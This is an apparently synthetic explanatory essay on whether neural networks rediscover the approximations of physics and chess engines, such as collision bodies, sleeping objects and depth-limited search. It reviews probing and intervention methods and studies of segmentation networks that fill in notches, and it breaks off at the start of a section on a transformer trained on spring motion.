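# Do neural networks rediscover the shortcuts in hand-built game engines, and does that help in auditing them?

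## Game engines, their shortcuts, and how to look for them in a network

A game engine is the software that computes what happens next in a game. The term covers two kinds of program. A physics engine simulates how objects in a video game move and collide, sacrificing some accuracy to run in real time. A game-playing engine chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go, traditionally with search and evaluation rules that programmers wrote by hand. In both cases the full calculation is far too large to carry out, so programmers rely on engineering shortcuts, meaning documented approximations that save computation.

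A neural network can do much of the same work without anybody writing the rules. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Training doesn't produce a description of the method the network learns, so researchers have looked inside trained networks for methods that engineers already understand. Auditors examine a trained network before people rely on it, to find out how it works and where it will fail. If networks often settle on the same shortcuts, a list of those shortcuts might help with this.

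### How a physics engine saves work

The suggestion that these shortcuts might turn up outside engines comes from cognitive science. In 2017, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues proposed in *Mind Games* that people predict everyday physics with something like a game engine in the head. To make the case, they went through the main tricks of physics engines one at a time, and their list also explains how such an engine works.

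The engine advances its world in short steps. Sixty steps a second usually give good results, according to Box2D's *Simulation*, a chapter of the manual for a free two-dimensional engine. At each step the engine adds up the forces on an object, changes its velocity and moves it. Even this arithmetic is approximate. An object that loses speed to drag obeys the equation dv/dt + cv = 0, where v is its speed and c the strength of the drag, and the exact solution multiplies the speed by e^(−ch) over a step of length h. Box2D's solver multiplies by 1/(1 + ch) instead, which takes less computation. With c = 1 and sixty steps a second, the exact rule leaves 36.8% of the speed after one second and Box2D's rule leaves 37.1%, a difference no player will notice. With c = 30, far above the usual range, the two rules leave 60.7% and 66.7% after a single step. Such an approximation has a characteristic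 error, so an outside observer can in principle tell which rule a simulator follows.

**Static and dynamic objects.** Engines separate static objects, such as walls and floors, from dynamic ones, which forces can move. The engine leaves static objects out of the force calculations altogether, rather than treating them as very heavy, and Box2D stores their mass as zero. Ullman and colleagues see a parallel in experiments where adults and children stand in a room whose walls move. The participants lose their balance, apparently because they take the walls to be fixed and infer that they themselves are falling.

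**Sleeping objects.** Most dynamic objects are at rest at any given moment, and an engine saves a great deal of computation by not calculating their motion. Ullman and colleagues describe a version in which an object goes to sleep once its velocity has stayed below a threshold ε for a number of steps S. It wakes when another body hits it, or when something that supports it moves or disappears. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, a guide to the PhysX engine, describes a variant based on kinetic energy. Each object has a counter that runs down while its energy stays below a threshold and resets when the energy rises above it. When the counter reaches zero, the object can go to sleep.

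Sleeping causes errors when the engine's list of events that wake an object leaves out one that should. In PhysX a change of gravity does not wake sleeping objects, so if a game turns gravity upside down, sleeping crates stay on the floor until the programmer wakes them. In Unity, a widely used engine that runs on PhysX, a sleeping object may not wake if a script moves a wall or floor directly instead of through the physics system, as Unity's *Introduction to rigid body physics* explains. *Physics Overview*, from an older Unity manual, includes the case where the wall or floor moves away from the sleeping object, so a crate can stay in midair after the floor under it has moved.

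**Collision bodies.** An engine keeps both a visible outline of every object, which may consist of thousands of polygons, and a collision body, a simplified shape that it uses to check for contact. A rubber duck's collision body might be a box or a convex hull, the shape cling film would take if stretched tightly around the duck. Checking two boxes for overlap takes a handful of comparisons.

The drawback of simplified collision shapes is that they fill in hollows. Roblox's *CollisionFidelity* lists four levels of detail that developers on the game platform can choose among. One is a plain box and another a single hull. The default builds the body from several convex pieces and is fast, but it can be inaccurate around holes, doorways and cavities, so a character may be blocked in an open doorway. A more precise option left its test phase in May 2020, according to Roblox's *New Studio Feature*.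 Filling in hollows can also help. Godot's *Troubleshooting physics issues*, a help page for another free engine, recommends simplified collision shapes for detailed scenery partly because removing small crevices makes the simulation more stable. An auditor could also look for filled-in notches in a neural network that has to represent the shapes of objects, such as one that marks out the objects in an image.

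**Separate phases for free motion and collision.** Objects that touch nothing move roughly according to force = mass × acceleration. A separate module checks for overlapping objects and applies different rules to any pair it finds. Some engines place a temporary spring between the two objects, and others push them apart until they no longer overlap. Since most pairs of objects are far apart, Box2D checks a pair in detail only if their bounding boxes overlap.

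Engines that move objects in steps and check for overlap afterwards are prone to tunnelling, the best-known error in the field, in which a fast object passes through a thin one. Godot's help page gives the example of a vehicle at 360 km/h, which travels about 1.67 metres between checks at sixty checks a second. A ball 10 centimetres wide, moving at that speed towards a wall 20 centimetres thick, would overlap the wall along only 30 centimetres of its path, so the engine would detect the collision on fewer than one pass in five. Checking four times as often would raise that to roughly seven passes in ten, for about four times the work. With continuous collision detection, the engine instead sweeps the shape along its path and calculates the moment of impact. Box2D does this by default when a moving object might cross a static one. It normally doesn't do so for two moving objects, to save computation,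 and programmers have to mark the fast ones as "bullets".

**Constraints in place of forces.** When two weights hang from a pulley, an engine can impose the rule that one goes down as far as the other goes up, instead of finding the tension in the rope and deriving the motion from it, as a physicist would. Hinges, axles and rigid rods work the same way, and a joint can break once the stress on it passes a set value. Box2D's *Overview* describes a constraint as removing degrees of freedom, so a flat object pinned to a wall can only rotate. The engine satisfies its constraints approximately. In Box2D, chains of welded bodies may flex whatever the settings, and long chains stretch. Conflicting forces cause a similar problem in tall stacks, which in Godot wobble and never quite come to rest.

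**Rigid, soft and fluid matter.** Engines use different methods for rigid objects, soft objects and fluids, because the last two take much more computation to simulate. Engines often simulate those two crudely. For example, a cape in Unity hangs and swings, but it reacts only to the colliders that the developer has listed for it, which must be spheres, capsules or tapered capsules. Unity's *Cloth* adds that the cloth exerts no force on anything it touches.

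### How a game-playing engine saves work

Chess is difficult because a position has so many possible continuations, even though the position and the rules can be described exactly. A player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a game lasts about 80 plies (a ply is one move by one side). *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis about a chess program that learned by playing itself, uses such figures to calculate a game tree of about 10^123 positions. An engine therefore looks a limited number of plies ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

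The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without searching further. In its traditional form it is a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some feature of the position and each w states how much that feature counts. The simplest version counts material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A player with a rook against a knight and a pawn then stands at 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine when Lai wrote, had nine groups of hand-written terms. They covered mobility (how many useful moves each piece has), the shelter around the king, the arrangement of the pawns, undefended pieces and more.

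Such a sum leaves out any feature that nobody wrote down, and a feature with the wrong weight makes it misleading. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) recounts a 2008 game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Because it had more material in a blocked position, Rybka avoided a draw by repetition, and it eventually lost. Stockfish has since combined its search with a small neural network for evaluation. The older terms remain a record of what engineers thought was worth computing.

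Game engines look ahead using tree search. In minimax, the standard method, the engine tries each of its own moves and each possible reply, scores the positions at the depth limit, and works backwards assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions the engine has to examine. Suppose one move guarantees the engine a level position, and it then finds that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook. The engine can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because none of them could make that move better than the first. Lai notes that with perfect move ordering, pruning reduces the effective number of moves per position to its square root. A six-ply search would shrink from about 1.8 billion final positions to tens of thousands.

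Unlike pruning, the depth limit alters the result of the search. If the last move inside the limit is a queen taking a pawn, the engine counts a pawn won, although the opponent may be about to recapture the queen. This is called the horizon effect, and searching deeper only moves the point where it occurs. An engine that cannot avoid a loss may also play a pointless check or sacrifice to push the loss past the limit, where the score doesn't include it. The usual remedy is quiescence search, in which the engine continues past the limit with captures, and perhaps checks and promotions, and evaluates the position only once it is quiet. Programmers disagree about which moves to include, since too many slow the main search and too few bring back the horizon effect.

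All of these methods depend on board bookkeeping, an exact record of which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is and which special moves remain legal. Many chess engines store the piece positions as 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square. They change a few bits for each move and restore them when the search takes the move back. Unlike the other methods, this saves time without introducing error. It is included here because it involves specific quantities that one can look for in a network.

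### The catalogue

A catalogue here means a list of engineering shortcuts, with the quantities each one computes and the errors it is known to cause.

| Shortcut | What it saves | Quantity it computes | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static objects | Force and position updates for walls and floors | A label, static or dynamic | Sleeping objects may not react when a script moves a "fixed" wall or floor |
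| Sleeping objects | Motion updates for anything at rest | Speed or kinetic energy against a threshold, and time spent below it | Objects stay put after gravity changes or their support goes |
| Collision bodies | Contact checks on the full visible outline | A box, a convex hull or a few convex pieces | Notches, holes and doorways fill in |
| Separate free-motion and collision phases | Solving for the exact moment of every contact | Positions at each step, and overlaps between them | Fast objects pass through thin walls |
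| Constraints in place of forces | Working out the forces inside ropes, rods and hinges | Permitted distances and angles, and departures from them | Welded chains flex and long chains stretch |
| Separate treatment of soft and fluid matter | Full simulation of everything that deforms | A category for each object, and particle positions for cloth or fluid | Cloth ignores most objects and pushes back on none |
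| Evaluation function | Searching to the end of the game | A weighted sum of material, mobility, king safety and other features | Misjudged positions where an unlisted feature decides |
| Depth-limited search with pruning | Visits to most of the game tree | The best score each side can force within the limit | Threats pushed past the search horizon |
| Board bookkeeping | Rebuilding the position after every move | The contents of each square, the side to move, remaining special moves | None, if the code is correct |

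### The argument that minds share these shortcuts

Ullman and colleagues gave a reason to expect that a system nobody programmed might contain something on this list, though their argument is about human minds. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People have to predict everyday physical events faster than the events happen, on very little power. The predictions need only look reasonable and hold for a second or two.
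2. A physics engine does a similar job under similar limits.
3. Exact simulation is out of reach under those limits, and engine programmers, who were not following findings in psychology, settled on a common stock of approximations.
4. Systems that solve the same problem under the same limits tend to arrive at similar approximations.
5. **So** psychologists should look for the programmers' approximations in the mind.

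Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe. Ullman and colleagues contrast both cases with scientific simulations of galaxies or folding proteins, which can run far slower than real time and which nobody expects to resemble everyday thought. For premise 3, they point to design choices that nearly all engines share, such as a separate collision module, and advise looking at those first.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is an unproven expectation about how problems get solved. There may be many ways to approximate a falling tower with little computation. The support for the premise comes from cases where human errors resemble engine errors. People expect a roly-poly toy to stay down after a push, and a simulator makes the same error if it replaces the toy with a box or hull of uniform density, which puts the centre of mass too high. Infants younger than about twelve and a half months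 expect an L-shaped block to stay on a ledge that would hold its bounding box but not the block itself. When one billiard ball hits another, people see the first as the cause and the second as the thing acted upon, although Newton's laws treat the two alike. An engine treats them differently, because the collision wakes the second ball, while the first goes to sleep some steps later, if at all.

Human perception may have shaped game engines, as Ullman and colleagues partly grant. People write engines for other people, and a programmer stops refining an approximation once it looks right. This could explain the resemblance between engines and the mind without any common pressure on both. Ullman and colleagues also do not expect every part of an engine to have a counterpart in the mind. They accept that people solve some problems by qualitative reasoning, without simulation, and that wheels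 and other spinning objects are hard for people to simulate at all.

Applying the argument to trained neural networks is a further step, and in 2017 its proponents were doubtful about the networks of the day. Their example was PhysNet, a Facebook network trained on thousands of labelled pictures to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. It beat people at judging new towers but did badly on towers with more blocks than those in its training set. They thought it was tracking patterns of pixels without representing blocks, mass or friction. They left open whether a network could learn a physics engine through general-purpose learning alone.

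The argument's premises also change when it is applied to a network. Engines put resting objects to sleep to save computation, but a standard network performs the same number of multiplications for every input, so it saves nothing by leaving a resting crate out of the calculation. A network is limited instead by its number of layers and weights. Training usually penalises the numerical distance from a recorded outcome, rather than how implausible the result looks to a player. The 2017 argument is also about physics, so applying it to chess evaluation or tree search extends it further. Networks and engineers may still converge on the same shortcuts, but the argument can only suggest where to look for them, and experiments are needed to find them.

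### Grades of evidence

If someone suspects that a network trained to predict how blocks move is using a sleep rule, the easiest evidence to collect is that it predicts slow blocks will come to rest, as an engine would. This match doesn't show that the network uses the rule, because any accurate predictor would give the same output, whatever its method. PhysNet shows how good a network's answers can be without the expected mechanism.

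Matching errors are stronger evidence of a shared shortcut, because accuracy alone would not lead a network to predict that a crate stays in the air after its floor vanishes. But the same error can have several causes. The infants who misjudge the L-shaped block might be using a bounding box, or they might equally be following a rule of thumb about how much of the block's underside touches the ledge. Other psychologists have used such a rule to explain how infants' judgements of support develop.

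A stronger kind of evidence comes from inside the network. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict a chosen quantity from them, such as the speed of a block. The researcher runs the network on many scenes and records the activations at some layer, along with the true value of the quantity in each scene. The probe is trained on some of the scenes. If it then predicts the value well on the rest, the quantity is decodable at that layer.

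A probe's success can mean less than it seems, because the information may already have been in the input. If a network receives two successive video frames, the pixels already imply a block's speed. A network with random weights scrambles those pixels but keeps some of the information in them, and a probe with thousands of activations to draw on may learn to recover the speed even though the network has learned nothing. To control for this, researchers train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design and compare the two scores. Only the difference between the scores is evidence of what the trained network has learned. If a probe reads speed with 90% accuracy from the trained network, that result is impressive if the probe scores 50% on the untrained one, but close to worthless if it scores 88%.

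Passing this control still does not show that the network uses the quantity, because training can leave a signal in the activations that has no effect on the output. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher needs an intervention, which means changing the activations to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. An intervention that pushes the activations along a chosen direction is also called steering. If the probe has found the direction that represents a block's speed, pushing the activations along it should make the network predict that this block travels further, while its neighbours behave as before. The researcher should also push equally hard in random directions. If those pushes disturb the prediction just as much, the first result shows only that the network is fragile.

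Anything that predicts motion needs speed in some form, so an intervention on speed can succeed perfectly even in a network that has no sleep rule. If a network does have the rule, lowering its internal value for a block's speed from just above some threshold to just below it should make the block freeze, but only after a certain number of steps. An experiment that found both the threshold and the delay would be strong evidence that the network uses the shortcut.

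### Where a match comes from

A network that passes such tests might still have got the method from an engineer. Convergence means that a network arrives at an engineer's method although neither its training data nor its design supplied it. Imitation means that a network reproduces the method because its training data or targets came from software that uses it. If a network learned from video of real falling blocks and then treated the notch of an L-shaped block as solid, that would be convergence. If the video came from a game engine that uses a box as the collision body for such blocks, the blocks on screen would really behave as boxes, and the network would have learned its world accurately. An auditor might care about the resulting error in either case, but only convergence supports the claim that similar limits lead to similar approximations.

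A match between a network and a hand-built engine can come partly from training and partly from the designers' choices. Lai's chess program learned its evaluation function from games against itself, but Lai first studied Stockfish's evaluation function for help in choosing how to represent a position to the network. Part of that representation therefore came from engineers, so the program is not a clean test of whether a network rediscovers the hand-written terms. For any reported match, it helps to know what produced the training examples, what the designers built into the inputs and the architecture, and whether the task could be done without the quantity in question.

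Engineering shortcuts differ from "shortcut learning", the common machine-learning term for a network's reliance on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and misses a cow on a beach. A collision body approximates an object's shape, and an engineer can list beforehand the places where it goes wrong, such as notches and doorways. Grass only accompanies the cow, and only someone who has studied the training pictures could guess that a beach would cause trouble. The same network can have both faults. For example, a network that judges towers of blocks might treat each block as a box and also rely on the fact that the tall towers in its training set usually fell. An investigator could use a catalogue of game-engine shortcuts to find the first fault but not the second,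 which comes from one particular set of pictures.

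## Simplified collision shapes in image segmentation networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, and the pixels labelled as belonging to an object form that object's mask. Training pushes each mask towards the object's exact outline, so it does not favour the simplified collision bodies used in a physics engine. Even so, some masks partly fill in an object's notches, and two studies have compared these masks with people's judgements of the same shapes.

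### How people judge notched shapes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, tested whether people track objects with something like a collision body. They used eight irregular polygons, each with a notch on one side and a convex side elsewhere. In the collision experiment, two polygons stood still for 1.6 seconds. Then one faded from view and the other began to move towards it, and participants pressed the space bar when they thought the two had met. Contact came between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds after the motion began. The videos came in pairs that had the same motion and the same true collision time, but differed in whether the moving polygon ended up inside the notch or met the convex side.

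People who track the exact outline should respond at the same time in both videos, while those who fill in the notch will see a shorter gap there and should press sooner. Li and colleagues recruited 226 people and analysed 178, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks or gave erratic answers on simple trials. After reaction time was subtracted, responses averaged 2.4 milliseconds late for the notch and 34.3 milliseconds late for the convex side.

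People therefore did not respond early to the notch in absolute terms. Their responses to the notch and to a convex side differed by about 32 milliseconds, which counts as evidence only if whatever delays the response to a convex side also delays the response to a notch. The difference is less than 1% of even the shortest collision time, but it appeared at all six collision times in the experiment and grew as the time got longer. This growth might mean that the remembered shape becomes coarser the longer the polygon is out of sight.

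In another experiment, which involved no collision, participants saw a polygon for one second, a blank screen for two and a polygon again for one, then reported whether it had changed. Sometimes the second polygon had a small piece added. Li and colleagues analysed answers from 50 people, who missed the addition more often when it was at the bottom of a notch than when it was on a convex side. They did better when it was inside a large hollow but away from the deepest part. This is evidence against people using the convex hull, because a hull would cover both the notch and the hollow.

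The shape people use seems to lie between the exact outline and the hull. Li and colleagues estimated where by fitting alpha-shapes, a family of outlines that range from the exact polygon to its hull, with a single number setting the coarseness. The best-fitting outline apparently depends on the task. It added 8 to 12% to the polygon's area in the collision task, 4.6% when the polygon passed behind a screen before changing, and 21.9% when people judged whether one polygon had caused another to move.

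It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from physical prediction. Li and colleagues included the version with a blank screen as a control, and expected changes in notches to become easier to spot once there was no motion to track. Every kind of change became easier to spot, but changes in notches were still harder to spot than the others. Holding a shape in memory for two seconds may be enough to blur it. When participants could compare two polygons side by side with no time limit, they made almost no mistakes. People can thus see a notch and still neglect it in a quick judgement, much as a physics engine draws an object in detail but uses a simpler shape to compute its collisions.

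### The change task

In *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues gave the task with the blank screen to seven networks. Six were versions of SegFormer, a segmentation network that comes in sizes from 3.8 to 84.7 million weights, and the seventh was DETR. The SegFormer networks had already been trained on photographs, and Gizdov and colleagues trained them further on artificial polygons that included none of the test shapes.

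Each network received the polygon before and after the change as two separate images. Gizdov and colleagues counted the pixels in the two masks, A_before and A_after, and compared the growth with the true area of the added piece, A_piece:

relative area change = (A_after − A_before) / A_piece.

A perfect network scores 1, and a network that does not respond to the piece scores 0. Suppose the piece covers 200 pixels. On a convex side, the mask might grow by 190 pixels, which gives a score of 0.95. At the bottom of a notch, the mask may already have covered 120 of those pixels before the piece was added, so it grows by only 80 and the score is 0.4. A low score in notches is therefore a sign that the network had filled them in.

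The networks did score lower for notches than for convex sides, and the gap shrank with more training and with larger networks. Gizdov and colleagues concluded that small networks form coarse shapes, as people do, while large ones produce too much detail. They suggested that the brain might also simplify shapes because its resources are limited.

They also turned the scores into yes-or-no answers, to compare them with how often people noticed a change. A change counted as detected if the score exceeded 1%, the threshold that best fitted the human data. The overall detection rate is therefore poor evidence of a match. The difference between notches and convex sides is better evidence, since the threshold was the same for both. Even so, 1% of a 200-pixel piece is two pixels, so a change counts as missed only when the mask hardly grows.

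### The collision task

The same group then added the collision experiment and tested many more networks. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, used 16 networks from four families, with between 3.7 and 391 million weights. They trained each one on 500 images of artificial polygons for 945 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights, and saved copies along the way. These networks cannot predict motion, so most of the prediction happens outside them:

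1. The network receives the opening frame of a video, in which both polygons are visible and still, and produces a mask of each.
2. A program moves the mask of the approaching polygon at its true velocity, which the researchers supply.
3. The time of the first frame in which the two masks overlap counts as the predicted collision time.

Any error in the predicted time must come from the shape of the masks. Gizdov and colleagues then calculated what they call the concavity effect. For videos with a true collision time τ, it is

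Δ(τ) = T_convex(τ) − T_concave(τ),

where T is the average predicted time for collisions with a convex side or a notch. A positive value means that the predicted collisions with notches come too early relative to the others.

For example, if a polygon moves one pixel per frame in a video with 100 frames a second and has 400 pixels to travel, the true collision time is 4 seconds. If the mask follows the convex side exactly, the predicted time there is also 4 seconds. If the mask fills in the last three pixels of the notch, the overlap comes after 397 frames, or 3.97 seconds. Filling in three pixels therefore produces an effect of 30 milliseconds, close to the human average of 31.17 milliseconds that Gizdov and colleagues got by averaging Li's data person by person.

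They measure error as the distance between the network's effect and the human one, after averaging over the six collision times. Early in training, the networks filled notches too much, and the effect was larger than in people. As the notches became sharper, the effect fell below the human value and kept falling. Each of the 16 networks had an effect within the 95% confidence interval for the human effect (22.7 to 39.6 milliseconds) at some point in training. The closest match came early, between steps 36 and 248.

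This changes the conclusion of the December study, in which small size seemed to make a network's shapes human-like. Size mainly affects when a network reaches the human-like stage. In the larger study, even the smallest network went on to draw notches too finely, and even the largest began by drawing them too coarsely. The smallest SegFormer's shapes were closest to people's at step 202, and the largest's at step 102. Larger networks tended to reach that stage earlier in all four families, though the trend was statistically significant only for SegFormer. The other families had only three or four sizes each, so a real trend in them would be hard to confirm.

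To check that the match did not depend on one sample of people, Gizdov and colleagues chose the best saved copy using half of the participants and measured its error on the other half. Over 200 such splits, the best network of each family had an average error of 5 to 8 milliseconds, compared with a human effect of 31 milliseconds. But a close match at some point in training was almost guaranteed, because any quantity that starts above the human value and gradually falls below it has to pass through it. If people had shown an effect of 20 or 45 milliseconds, a different saved copy would probably have matched just as well. The splits also test the match only on new people, since both halves watched the same videos.

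The agreement with people is also only in averages. At its best point, the medium-sized version of DeepLabV3+ had an average effect of 29.3 milliseconds, very close to the human figure, but it predicted an earlier collision for the notch in only 31 of the 48 pairs of videos. In people, the effect grows from 20.7 to 53.0 milliseconds as the collision time gets longer, and a network given one still frame cannot reproduce this growth.

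It was less predictable that masks would be coarser in notches than on convex sides. If a network's errors had been equally large everywhere, the effect could have stayed near zero throughout training. Some of the difference remains after the human-like stage. In the larger study's change task, which measured the mask's growth relative to the area of the whole polygon, fully trained networks still detected additions to convex sides more often than additions to notches over a wide range of thresholds.

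### Is a coarse mask a collision body?

The networks were not imitating a game engine, because the training masks followed the polygons exactly and no engine supplied simplified shapes. Gizdov and colleagues also tested whether the coarse stage was left over from the networks' earlier training on natural images. They trained the DINOv2 family again from random weights, and the error on the held-out participants was between 5.5 and 6.3 milliseconds with or without the earlier training.

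The design of the networks may have caused some of the coarseness. Many segmentation networks predict their masks on a grid with a quarter or an eighth of the image's resolution and then enlarge the result, as Chen, Chiu and Wu (2020) explain in *Spectral Analysis for Semantic Segmentation with Applications on Feature Truncation*. Engineers chose this grid to save computation. When a cell covers eight by eight pixels, the tip of a narrow notch can fit inside it. But the grid stays the same throughout training, so it cannot explain why the notches are filled at step 40 and much sharper by step 945.

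A larger problem for the claim of convergence is that the networks don't need a collision body. They never predict contact, and the researchers' program moves the masks and checks for overlap. Unlike an engine, a segmentation network has only one shape for each object, a mask that becomes more detailed during training. A coarse mask also doesn't reduce the network's computation.

To test how special the networks' shapes are, Gizdov and colleagues also applied four standard geometric operations to the exact polygons. They tuned the three operations that have a setting to fit the human data, then ran the resulting shapes through the same collision program.

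| Shape used for the prediction | How it changes the exact outline | Error against people (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological closing | Grows the shape by a fixed distance, then shrinks it by the same distance, which closes narrow gaps | 1.6 |
| Alpha-shape | Smooths hollows up to a chosen coarseness | 3.2 |
| Dilation | Grows the shape by a fixed distance in every direction | 4.8 |
| Convex hull | Fills every hollow completely | 412.8 |
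| Network masks at their best saved copies | Depends on the stage of training | 0.8 to 14.5 |

Morphological closing, an old image-processing operation with one adjustable number, matches the human average about as well as the best networks do. Even plain dilation comes close, because it makes the two walls of a notch grow towards each other. A match with the human average is therefore weak evidence of how a person or a network arrives at the shape. Gizdov and colleagues accept that simple geometry fits equally well. They present the networks as an account of how such shapes could arise in a general-purpose learner.

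The convex hull is the only one of the four that Li and colleagues list among the usual collision shapes of game engines, and it does far worse than the others. Its error of 412.8 milliseconds implies a concavity effect of about 444 milliseconds, around fourteen times the human figure. People and half-trained networks resemble each other much more than either resembles an engine that uses hulls. A collision body made of several convex pieces, like Roblox's default, would follow the outline of a notch more closely. The comparison did not include one, so a better match with engines remains possible.

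On this evidence, the networks have not converged on the engineer's method. They go through a stage where they fill in notches, which is one of the errors in the catalogue, but nobody has shown that they do this for the same reason as the engineer.

### Limited resources or the order of learning

Gizdov and colleagues attribute the coarse stage to limited resources. A network that is small or has had little training can't represent every detail, so it captures only the overall form. The human brain also has limited energy, time and resolution, and they think it may simplify shapes for a similar reason. If this is right, the networks support the 2017 argument that similar limits lead to similar approximations.

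A rival explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn coarse structure before fine detail, which could simplify shapes even without a shortage of resources. Any pattern can be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry the gradual changes and high frequencies the abrupt ones. For a polygon, the low frequencies give a rounded blob of about the right size and position, and the high frequencies add the edges and notches. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks learning sums of waves fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones were up to ten times as strong.

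Chen and colleagues found a reason to expect the same order in segmentation. They split the usual training loss, the number that training reduces, into contributions from different frequencies. For the version of DeepLabV3+ they trained on everyday photographs, discarding all detail finer than about eight pixels changed the loss by only 1.7%. On street scenes the figure was 6.5%. Sharpening a notch therefore lowers the loss very little until the rest of the mask is right. The low-frequency part of the loss also fell clearly as training progressed.

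Image classifiers show a related pattern. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports that during training, networks first use simple correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use the information that encodes edges.

The two explanations differ on what happens to a small network as training continues. If its size were the obstacle, its notches would stay filled however long it trained. In the larger study, the notches became too sharp, even in a network with 3.7 million weights, so none of these networks was too small for the task. This favours the explanation based on the order of learning. Gizdov and colleagues count training time as a resource, and in that sense a half-trained network is short of resources. But this weakens the comparison with people, because an adult has had decades of practice with shapes, and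 Li's participants saw the notches accurately when they had time to look.

There is some evidence against this. In an earlier version of the larger study, Gizdov and colleagues pruned trained SegFormer networks by setting their smallest weights to zero, without further training. The masks became coarser again, and were closest to people's after moderate pruning. The order of learning cannot explain this, since the networks had already learned the fine detail. But deleting weights damages a network in many ways at once, and the coarse masks may simply be a result of that damage. The revised version lists architecture, size and training time as the factors it varies, but no longer includes pruning.

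Spectral bias also leaves part of the pattern unexplained. If an early mask were just a blurred polygon, with every pixel kept where the blurred value is above one half, protruding corners should disappear as notches fill in. At the tip of a right-angled notch, the blurred value would be 0.75, because three quarters of the surrounding area belongs to the polygon, while at the tip of a protruding right-angled corner it would be only 0.25. Yet both studies describe convex parts that stayed sharp while the notches filled. Something besides blurring seems to be involved, and a general shortage of resources doesn't obviously explain it either.

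The training images may be responsible for some of it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that coarse patterns happen to be frequent. This fits the artificial polygons, which were all nearly the same size and centered in the image, while their one to four notches varied in position and shape. A network could learn the central blob early because it appeared in every image. Training on polygons whose notch is always in the same place would test this.

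Changing the training method could help show whether a network fills notches because it is too small or because of the order in which it learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a result, credited to Vasudeva and colleagues, about networks with two linear layers. Under ordinary gradient descent, such a network learns the components of its task one after another, and a component half as strong takes about twice as long. Under a variant called spectral gradient descent, it learns them all at the same speed. Segmentation networks are far more complicated, so the result may not carry over. If it does, training with the variant should remove a coarse stage caused by the order of learning, but networks that fill notches because they are too small should still fill them.

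## Time-stepping rules in a transformer trained on a spring

A physics engine has to calculate where a moving object will be one step later. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small networks to do the same. They listed three methods that people use for this calculation and tested the networks for each one. This was an early direct test of human methods as hypotheses about what a network computes.

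### The task and the three candidate methods

The object is a mass on a spring. Its distance x from the resting point obeys the equation

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0,

where ω sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ how strongly friction damps the motion. The main experiment had no damping. Each training sequence gave the position and velocity of one mass at 65 evenly spaced moments, and the network had to predict each pair of numbers from the pairs before it. The frequency and the time step varied between sequences, and the input included neither.

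Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier points in a sequence. These transformers had one to five layers and a width of 2 to 32 activations, far smaller than the video models in which other researchers have looked for speed and direction.

All three candidate methods start from the same equation for the spring, ds/dt = As, where the state s = (x, v) consists of position and velocity, and A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ). The methods differ in how they use this equation to compute the state a time Δt later.

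A linear multistep method mixes several recent states and their rates of change in fixed proportions α and β (some versions also use the rate of change at the new state):

sₙ₊₁ = Σ αⱼ sₙ₋ⱼ + Σ βⱼ (AΔt) sₙ₋ⱼ.

A Taylor expansion uses only the latest state, but corrects for the way the rate of change itself changes during the step, up to some order k:

sₙ₊₁ = (I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2! + … + (AΔt)ᵏ/k!) sₙ.

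Here I is the matrix that leaves a state as it is. The matrix exponential is the same series with infinitely many terms, and it is exact for a step of any length:

sₙ₊₁ = e^(AΔt) sₙ.

Without damping, the matrix e^(AΔt) has rows (cos ωΔt, (sin ωΔt)/ω) and (−ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt).

Each method computes its own intermediate, a quantity that is neither input nor output. The intermediate is AΔt for the multistep method, a higher power of AΔt for the Taylor expansion (Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the cube), and e^(AΔt) for the matrix exponential.

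Euler's rule, sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt sₙ, is both the simplest multistep method and the first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose ω = 1 and the mass starts at x = 1 with v = 0. The state (x, v) then changes at a rate of (0, −1), because the mass isn't moving yet but is accelerating towards the centre. With a step of 0.1, Euler's rule gives (1, −0.1), and the true state is (cos 0.1, −sin 0.1), or about (0.995, −0.0998). With a step of 2, Euler's rule gives (1, −2), but the mass has passed the centre by then and its true state is about (−0.42, −0.91).

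| Rule | State after a step of 0.1 | State after a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's rule | (1, −0.1) | (1, −2) |
| Two-step Adams rule, a multistep method | (0.995, −0.1002) | (0.09, −3.42) |
| Taylor expansion to third order | (0.995, −0.0998) | (−1, −0.67) |
| Matrix exponential | (0.995, −0.0998) | (−0.42, −0.91) |

The two-step Adams rule adds AΔt(3/2 sₙ − 1/2 sₙ₋₁) to the latest state. Like the third-order expansion, it improves on Euler's rule for the short step but is still badly wrong for the long one.

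### Four criteria, tried out on a simpler task

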